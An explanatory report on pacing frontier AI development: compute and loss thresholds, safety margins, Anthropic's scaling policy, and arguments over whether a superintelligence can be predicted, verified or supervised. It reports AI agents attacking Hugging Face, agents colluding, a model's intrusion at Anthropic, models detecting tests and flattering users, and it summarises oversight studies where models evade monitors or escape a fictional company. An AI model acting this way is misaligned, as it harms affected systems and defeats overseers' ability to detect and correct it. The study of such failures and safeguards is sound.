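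Kaplan's figure does not show that Anthropic as a whole would escape a 10²⁶ threshold. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement covers "most" models, so the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more. What a law covers therefore depends on whether its duties apply only to models above the threshold or to any developer that has trained one.

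The figure is a bigger problem for international agreements. backslashN points out that the figure includes post-training, and that many proposed agreements rely on monitoring the computing clusters large enough to train dangerous models. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days, and a run of 10²⁵ takes about 2,900 chips for the same time. Inspectors would have to find many more sites of the smaller size.

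### Loss as a common limit

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Companies would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects current auditing methods to deteriorate further as loss approaches 0.68–0.70.

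Limits on loss would capture some progress that compute thresholds miss, because better pretraining methods lower the loss even when computation stays the same. But companies would first have to agree on units. The forum writer Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models give a 120-character passage the same probability, for a total loss of 24. If one model splits it into 30 tokens and the other into 40, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.60. Only the second model would have fallen below a limit of 0.70, although both predict the passage equally well. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.20 for both.

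OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was not difficult and that the company had not yet made a specific proposal. The companies would also need to use the same text. For now, outsiders can compare only the slopes of the companies' curves, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply.

Kaplan welcomed shared measures but had three objections to using loss alone as a limit:

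- Loss leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, such as o3's over GPT-4o.
- Developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the evaluation.
- A cap would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

Lorica notes a related concern from Anthropic that companies could use the wait to find better training methods, then advance very quickly once the limit rose.

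Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open models that reason at length, capability-index scores at a fixed pretraining loss rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that also held under a cap, a gain that now takes a year would take about 23 months (range 16 to 34). Ivanov treats this slowdown as the most a cap could achieve, since companies would move effort into post-training, and is unsure that the result applies to the leading closed models. Even so, nearly halving the pace of progress would be a large effect for a single rule.

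Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment replying to Davidmanheim, thought a developer could easily cheat by raising a model's perplexity while hardly reducing the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim agreed that this would be easy on a known data set, but thought most other measures would be easier to game. Evaluators could make cheating harder by choosing the test text after the developer had finished training.

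As an alternative, Kaplan proposes tracking overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others and keep working with outside evaluators. These measures would account for reinforcement learning, but companies would have to agree on several numbers instead of one, and two of them are much harder to measure than loss.

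### Working out the margin

An operator has to start building safeguards before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose it assumes that a model with a time horizon of 100 hours could do serious damage without new safeguards, and that preparing them takes six months. If horizons double every d months, work has to begin at:

starting level = danger level / 2^(preparation time / d)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the starting level is 100 / 2^(6/3.6), or about 32 hours. The longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured for public models in November was 27 hours, so the operator would have less than four weeks left. With a two-month doubling time, the starting level is 12.5 hours, and the operator would already be more than two months late.

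The choice of danger level matters just as much, and nobody knows at what horizon models become dangerous. If the true level is 50 hours instead of 100, the operator has to start one doubling sooner, at a horizon of about 16 hours.

The margin also depends on how often the operator tests, because a model can cross the line just after a test. The operator can allow for this by adding the time between tests to the preparation time. With a 3.6-month doubling, monthly tests lower the starting level from 32 hours to 26, and quarterly tests lower it to 18. Today's level of 27 hours is above both. If better prompts and agent programs might also raise a model's measured horizon by half, the starting level under quarterly testing falls to 12 hours.

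These figures are for public models. A company's internal models may be further ahead, so the company has to test models during training and before using them internally.

A margin this wide will sometimes make an operator prepare too early. That can still be the better choice if preparing costs much less than having no safeguards when they are needed. If early preparation costs $50 million and would prevent $5 billion of damage, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of needing it is above 1%.

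### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from automating research rather than from growth in computation or other inputs.

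In a stock-market filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment of the company that Anthropic had already met it.

METR's central estimate was that the pace had doubled, which is almost exactly the threshold. But if the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much was 20% faster than the average METR used as its baseline, the speed-up falls from 2 to about 1.7, below the threshold. The policy's wording on cause supports Cotra's position, because automation need only be a plausible explanation, and METR thought it probably accounted for most of the change. Acceleration that the company expects but hasn't yet seen also counts under the policy. Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold, but outsiders can't be sure while the company withholds most of the important evidence.

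The dispute arose partly because the threshold has no safety margin. If Anthropic had committed to act once the upper end of the estimated range reached 2, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would have triggered that commitment without anyone having to settle the central estimate.

Regular publication would also make it easier to see such a threshold approaching. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements: how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. The paper includes Anthropic's current figures.

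### Judging a claim of low risk

A company can argue that its models pose little risk because they cannot do serious harm, because safeguards would stop them, or because they have no inclination to do it. An outside assessor needs to find out which of these arguments supports the claim, since the first weakens as models become more capable.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR examined the claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of its models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by almost 80% in three months, so part of the basis for the July claim could have weakened by the time the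 review came out.

METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk, so its agreement adds only limited support. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An assessor in METR's position could ask the company to state the capability level at which its claim would no longer hold. The company could then apply the margin calculation to that level to set a date by which safeguards or alignment evidence must replace the argument from inability.

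### What happens on crossing

When a model crosses a threshold, its operator could restrict its tools, delay its release, or slow or stop its training. OpenAI slowed its most advanced training only after the July attack had done harm. A written limit on unauthorised communication between agents could have triggered the slowdown weeks earlier.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slowing down before the next such failure. He argues that AI's growing role in building its successors has made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer, and that the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if the agents had been just as misaligned but more capable. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of such agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

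Amodei's plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its competitors, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the company has begun working with them. That essay also proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still rejects a complete stop, because he thinks it is infeasible, would give up great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

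The value of slowing down depends on what people do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. Current models do show them, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that a method is unlikely to appear soon. If so, a pause that required such evidence before resuming would last indefinitely, and a weaker requirement would only postpone the danger.

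### Whether limits would survive competition

Some evidence suggests companies could agree on limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. Anthropic has discussed the pace of development with OpenAI, according to 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes Altman as saying that AI companies agreed to establish safety standards under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Evaluators inside the companies could check compliance without publishing trade secrets, much as bank supervisors do.

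But each of these companies would fall behind if it kept to a limit that others ignored. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a company that stops for six months while a competitor continues will have models with a horizon about a third as long as the competitor's. Karpf doubts that an industry in such a race should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made the proposal. Amodei agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse. He also says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, so voluntary limits are probably most useful as drafts of binding ones.

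A binding limit can still fail if companies can relabel their work. Stein-Perlman would cap the computation that companies spend on AI research, because a limit on finished models lets them keep accumulating better methods. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define what such a cap should cover. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but it would discourage safety research and customer access. They therefore exempt some kinds of work, count doubtful cases towards the cap, and pay little attention to work that uses very little computation.

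Under this approach, an evaluator checks how many chips a company used for each kind of work. That is easier to verify than whether progress is twice as fast as in some earlier period, or whether monitoring has reached a milestone that nobody has yet defined.

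## Whether operators can predict and control a superintelligent system

Capability thresholds and staged release work only if the operator can notice a failure and respond before the damage is permanent. Some researchers argue that no operator could do this with a superintelligence. They cite the difficulty of predicting a more intelligent agent, mathematical limits on checking programs, and the way training shapes a system's aims. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the evidence comes from theorems, games and weaker models.

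### Predicting a better player

The novelist Vernor Vinge once tried to write about a being far more intelligent than people. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* recounts that the editor John Campbell rejected the story, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else". Vinge came to think that extrapolation fails once people create intelligences greater than their own.

IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who could predict its every move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that programmers who want a program to play superhuman chess must give up being able to predict its exact moves without a computer's help.

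Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) turns this into a general proof. Anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions. The proof rules out only a person predicting all the decisions unaided. A beginner can often guess that Deep Blue will recapture a queen, and anyone with a copy of the program can find its next move by running it. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance.

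Predicting the result of a game is much easier than predicting the moves. Under the Elo system used for chess ratings, a player's expected score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

Under the Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 0.91, and a player with an 800-point lead has an expected score of 0.99. When the gap is this large, a spectator who knows only the ratings can be nearly certain who will win without being able to predict the moves.

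The LessWrong page compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program that moves at random. Suppose a spectator has no idea what Deep Blue will do and gives each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5%. The spectator would give the same probabilities for the random program, but would expect Deep Blue to win and the random program to lose. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably good for a reason the spectator missed, while a surprising move by the random program is probably a blunder.

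Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose friend is driving them to the airport. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns but can confidently predict the destination, knowing only that the friend wants to get there and is a competent driver.

### When nobody knows the aims

This kind of prediction fails if the passenger is wrong about where the driver wants to go. Suppose the passenger is 90% sure that the driver is heading for the airport, and the driver reaches the intended destination 80% of the time. Ignoring arrivals by luck, the chance of reaching the airport is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. A perfect driver would raise it only to 90%, and would also more reliably take the passenger to the wrong place if the passenger had misjudged the destination. Likewise, the more capable a system is, the more the outcome depends on whether it has the right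 aims.

Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested using the values of a superintelligence's creators to predict what a world run by it would be like. This works only if the creators succeed in giving the system their values. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested ruling out anything that would break the laws of physics. This is sound, but it rules out very little of what worries an operator.

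An operator can make some predictions about a system without knowing its aims. The LessWrong page describes a hypothetical alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer could infer that the machine moves energy efficiently without knowing what the energy is for. Many aims require energy, money or computing power, so an operator can expect a capable system with unknown aims to seek them. This is a reason for caution because people need the same resources.

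An operator can also rely on limits to what a system can reach. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over. An agent that can write code, use the internet and talk to people has no such limit. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when they were supposed to be solving security exercises.

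In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) asks how people could control something they can neither understand nor predict. The chess example shows that an operator can control a system without predicting its actions. But the operator must then know either the system's aims or the limits of what it can do, and operators currently have trouble establishing the aims of much weaker systems.

### The halting problem and harmful programs

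A different argument comes from computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can calculate. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

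Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use this result to show that no program can identify all harmful programs:

1. Suppose a program called Harm could look at any program and its input, and always correctly answer whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Nobody knows whether T stops.
3. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation, where it can do no harm, and then carries out an action that harms people.
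4. The new program harms people only if T stops, because otherwise it never gets to the harmful action.
5. Harm's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether T stops.
6. This would work for every T and I, which contradicts Turing's result. Harm cannot exist.

To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that such a system can run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Checking the system would then be as hard as checking every program.

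The result is a special case of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Rice's theorem applies to any property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack, such as "harms people" or "prints the letter X". No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length, which a computer can easily check.

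In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that the problem of controlling a superintelligence has no solution. He argues that people could make AI safer but never completely safe, and that anything short of complete safety is inadequate when human survival is at stake. He deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that engineers can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses.

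The mathematical support for this wider claim is weaker than for Rice's theorem. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) grades dozens of such results by how well established they are. It lists Rice's theorem as proved. It marks the unpredictability of superhuman AI as not fully rigorous and raises a question about how to define "superhuman". It marks the uncontrollability of AI as not fully rigorous and limited to "degenerate conditions", meaning extreme special cases. The paper concludes that such results rule out 100% guarantees of security, but that the risk could still be very low.

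### What the theorem leaves open

The main reply came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, whose *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem concerns a checker for arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, anyone can see that a program that prints one harmless sentence and stops is safe.

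An operator could run only the programs it can verify. Suppose that in some programming language, one command is the only way to reach a network, and programs cannot create new code. A checker that rejects every program containing that command and approves the rest would never approve a program that uses the network. It would also reject some programs that contain the command but never execute it. Rice's theorem implies that any checker that always reaches a verdict and never approves a program that uses the network must also reject some programs that don't use it.

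CSER also disputes the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people choose calculations that help with what they are doing. Engineers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs, and it might still surpass people at every task people routinely face.

Despite such theorems, people can sometimes settle a great deal, as work on "busy beavers" shows. These are simple machines that start with a blank tape and write the most symbols of any machine their size that eventually stops. No general method can identify them all. Alfonseca and colleagues report that about 40 machines with five internal states remained unresolved, and that the record-holder ran for 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case. But the problem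 gets much harder as the machines get larger. A six-state machine found in 2010 runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before it stops.

The same theorem applies to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening an app will not set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people still use their phones. The theorem alone therefore does not show that a superintelligence would be more dangerous than ordinary software. But they doubt that people would be justified in trusting a superintelligence the same way, because it would learn and would take in far more information about the world than the train-scheduling programs that engineers can formally verify.

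CSER likewise warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are hard to predict in practice. This is the more serious problem for an operator today. Nobody can prove that a leading language model will not cause harm, so an operator that ran only verified systems could not run any of these models.

### Systems built to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem and conclude that engineers should build AI from parts with proven properties. A standard neural network does a fixed number of calculations for each output, so it always halts. An operator could in principle test every input of a given length, but there are 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible inputs of 300 bits (about 38 characters of text), more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

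A filter is more practical. A second program, the judge, examines each input and output. If it rejects the pair, the system sends a harmless standard reply instead. The system therefore sends only approved outputs or the standard reply, whatever the network produces. This requires the network to halt, because the judge cannot assess an output that never arrives.

This guarantee does not hold for agents. A language model stops writing when it reaches a length limit, but an agent program keeps returning the result of each action to the model and prompting it for the next one, perhaps forever. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. Another option is a penalty that grows with time. If no outcome is worth more than 100 points and each hour subtracts one point, the agent gains nothing by working for more than 100 hours.

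Melo and colleagues say that a system that always halts can still be misaligned. Halting only means that a computer could in principle check its alignment. Most of the remaining difficulty is in writing the judge. A judge that decides whether an action is harmless would need a formal definition of harm. If the judge examined each action separately, it might also approve every step of a harmful plan.

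In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) agrees that an operator could in principle check one fixed, finite system, although the calculation could be impossibly long. The paper's new result is that for some kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the change will preserve its safety. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its safety status after the change".

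Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that an operator can have a lasting certificate of safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. CSER's reply applies here too, because the operator does not have to judge every possible change and could reject any that comes without a proof of safety. The certificate would last as long as the operator enforced that rule, but the system would lose any improvements it could not prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita fairly describes such methods as sacrificing generality, speed or exactness.

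### Unintended aims and a single chance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do not claim that safe superintelligence is mathematically impossible. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky objects to that claim because it covers every design that anyone could ever think of. The argument in their book is about systems made by current methods, and it needs four premises:

- Training gives a system aims that its developers did not intend.
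- A superintelligence pursuing those aims would leave no room for people.
- Developers will not find and fix the error while the system is still weak enough to correct.
- The first serious failure will be final, because people cannot stop a system that outmatches them.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supports the premise about unintended aims with comparisons to evolution. Squirrels hoard nuts without understanding winter, because evolution could produce an instinct more easily than an ability to plan. People like sweet food because it usually nourished their ancestors, but this taste now leads them to food that harms them. Similarly, an AI system's aim could match its developers' wishes in training but diverge from them once the system has more options.

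In the experiments on insecure code and reward exploits, models acquired broad tendencies that nobody had chosen, which supports this premise. The experiments are weaker evidence that a superintelligence would have alien aims. Anthropic's training on ethical reasons also brought models closer to what the company wanted, at least in the situations it tested.

No experiment has tested whether unintended aims would be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system to cause human extinction as a side effect of pursuing something that would seem pointless to people. This follows if the system wants as much as possible of something and gives no weight to human life, but not if its aims include some concern for people or it is satisfied with a limited amount.

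The evidence partly supports the premise about late discovery. The book argues that developers can test their methods only before an AI could overpower humanity, but need them to work afterwards. Developers often discover errors late. OpenAI noticed the flattery in GPT-4o only after release, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover an intrusion by one of its models. Late discovery is more likely when models recognise that they are being tested. But both companies found these errors while the systems were still too weak to prevent a correction.

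No direct evidence supports the claim that the first serious failure will be final, and none could exist before such a failure. The book compares a superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers cannot repair after launch. So far, operators have been able to respond to failures by withdrawing a model or tightening its restrictions. The July attack was a serious failure, and people survived it, so the claim must refer to the first serious failure of a system that can resist human control. Whether smaller failures would give enough warning depends on how quickly systems gain that ability.

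Doubts about several premises reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. Someone who gave the first of the four premises a 90% chance of being true, and each later premise a 50% chance if the earlier ones were true, would put the chance that all four are true at about 11%, which is too high for an operator to dismiss.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a single system that outmatches everyone. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took decades to spread. They also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern tools and institutions make people far more powerful than their distant ancestors, and AI can add to those tools.

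They also doubt that AI will far surpass people at most tasks that matter. Chess rewards deep calculation, but chance and missing information limit how accurate an election forecast can be. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to expose faults before they become catastrophic. A company would not put an AI system in charge of a factory if the system had misunderstood simple instructions in an office. Organisations also have many ways to control a system whose aims they cannot verify, such as limiting its access to what its task requires, monitoring it, auditing its work, and installing automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much human work to shift towards this kind of supervision.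 They recommend policies that help society withstand and recover from failures, instead of policies that try to keep AI in a few hands.

Events since 2025 have weakened parts of this case. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories does not slow an AI company's use of its own models, and the July attack came from agents that OpenAI was running internally. In mathematics, as in chess, AI can now do what the best people had failed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol was also much better than machine learning researchers at forecasting the side effects of training data, though Narayanan and Kapoor had a different kind of forecasting in mind.

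Their advice on control has held up better. OpenAI's failure to isolate its agents in July suggests that ordinary security measures matter but need to be much stronger when the system they contain is looking for gaps in them.

### Correcting each system with help from the last

Many AI researchers hope that people will always have help from other AI models in supervising a superintelligence. Operators would use today's models to test, monitor and correct slightly better ones, then use the corrected models to supervise the next generation. Researchers call this approach scalable oversight. In one version, debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that pointing out a flaw in a false argument is easier than finding the truth alone.

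The case for gradual correction is that each step is small. A supervisor only has to handle a system somewhat more capable than itself, and what the operator learns from each generation's failures helps with the next. AI supervisors can also read far more records than people can, and as models improve, they can do more safety research. Anthropic's teams of AI agents have already reduced several measurable failures in small models.

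The approach depends on trustworthy supervisors. Models trained on similar data may share the same blind spots, and a supervisor might cooperate with the system it is meant to watch. OpenAI's agents helped one another in July even when the scoring did not reward it. Operators also have little time to check each system. If capabilities keep doubling every few months, an operator that needs half a year to check one generation will be using the next before it finishes.

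Gumbau Mezquita objects that a system can fool a weaker supervisor, while an equally capable supervisor needs a supervisor of its own, and so on. This rules out a perfect guarantee, but a supervisor that catches most failures could still be very useful.

### Supervision across a capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well language models supervise stronger ones. They had models play four games, each with a supervisor and an opponent trying to evade supervision:

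- Mafia: five villagers try to identify one hidden killer through discussion.
- Debate: a judge tries to pick the true answer after hearing two models argue.
- Backdoor Code: an inspector looks for a deliberate malfunction hidden in a program.
- Wargames: a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company, with another model narrating and deciding the result.

The team matched supervisors and opponents of different strengths, and calculated separate Elo ratings for each role. It then fitted lines showing how these ratings changed with general ability, measured by how often users preferred a model's answers on the website Chatbot Arena. A 400-point gap on that site means users would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time.

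The team used these lines to estimate the chance of successfully supervising a system 400 points stronger, either directly or through a chain of intermediate models. The table gives the result for the best number of steps.

| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Effect of greater general ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both sides improved, supervisors faster |
| Debate | 51.7% | Supervisors improved, opponents did not |
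| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both sides improved, opponents faster |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Supervisors improved, opponents hardly did |

Success rates fell further as the gap grew. The Debate figure is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

The calculation multiplies the success rates of the steps in a chain, because one failure breaks the chain. A simplified example with a 400-point gap shows when extra steps help. It assumes that each side's game rating rises one point for each point of general ability, and that the rules give the supervisor a lead when both sides have equal general ability.

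| Supervisor's lead at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

The lead matters much more than the number of steps. An operator should therefore look for ways to make supervision easier than evasion, for example by restricting the system's access or giving the supervisor complete records. Without such a lead, adding intermediate supervisors makes the result worse.

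Engels and colleagues assume that future models will follow the fitted lines, that neither side's skill will level off, and that each step's success is independent of the others. The last assumption would fail if supervisors shared blind spots. They also told the models to be deceptive, and deception that arises in training may be different. The games were simple, and people could often spot the hidden malfunctions easily. More capable models did better at Backdoor Code because more of their malfunctions worked, not because they hid them better. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of the risk from a real superintelligence, but the method could produce better estimates from more realistic tests.

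These success rates are for a single contest, and an operator may get many. A supervisor that catches 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of catching at least one in 20, and one discovery could be enough to expose the system's aims. But if the first successful evasion causes permanent loss of control, the supervisor has only a 10% chance of preventing that loss on the first attempt.

The team also calculates how such risks accumulate. If p is the chance of permanently losing control at each new generation of AI, the chance of still having control after n generations is:

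P(control) = (1 − p)^n

With p = 10%, it falls below half after seven generations, and with p = 1%, after 69. Engels and colleagues compare this with nuclear power, where the US standard for damage to a reactor core is less than one case in 10,000 years of operation. Experts disagree widely about p. Engels and colleagues cite estimates ranging from negligible, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 10–20%, by Dario Amodei in 2023, and higher.

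### Provable bounds and limited tools

A proof could let a weak supervisor check the work of a much stronger system. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a small, simple checking program can verify every step. Similarly, finding the factors of 8,633 takes many trials, while checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. The operator could ask an untrusted AI system to write a program and a proof that the program stays within certain bounds, then run the program only if the checker accepts the proof. The operator would have to trust the checker and the statement of the bounds, but not the system that wrote the program.

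Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the study on supervision, and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable general AI. As Melo and colleagues describe the proposal, engineers would build AI from components with proven safety properties, using formal contracts and hardware that enforces them. AI's recent success in mathematics makes the proposal more practical, because finding the proofs used to be one of the main obstacles.

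Engineers can put simple bounds on a system's output without understanding the network that produces it. Suppose a neural network controls an insulin pump, and a final step changes any dose above 5 units to 5 and any negative dose to zero. The pump's program can never order more than 5 units at a time, whatever the network has learned. But a dose of 5 units could still harm a particular patient, and repeated doses could add up. To prevent such harm, the engineers would also need a bound on the total dose and a correct model of how patients respond.

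For a general agent, stating the bound is harder than proving it. Engineers can define "never opens a network connection" precisely, but no one has a formal definition of "never harms anyone". A proof also covers only what its model of the world includes. An agent confined to text might persuade an employee to open the connection, and a proof about the agent's code would not rule that out.

Aguirre proposes avoiding the problem by not building a superintelligence. In this view, the dangerous systems combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, so developers should build "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. Such a tool might be brilliant at designing drugs but unable to act alone, or it might act alone but only in a narrow field. Governments would enforce this through legal liability and hard limits on the computation used to train and run AI, with some of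 the limits built into the chips.

Limited tools would be easier to keep within bounds, but they would lack some of the benefits companies hope to get from general agents. The limits would also need continuing enforcement. Melo's example of the agent loop shows how easily someone can add autonomy to a model that only answers questions, so Aguirre's limits would have to apply to how people run AI systems as well as how they train them.
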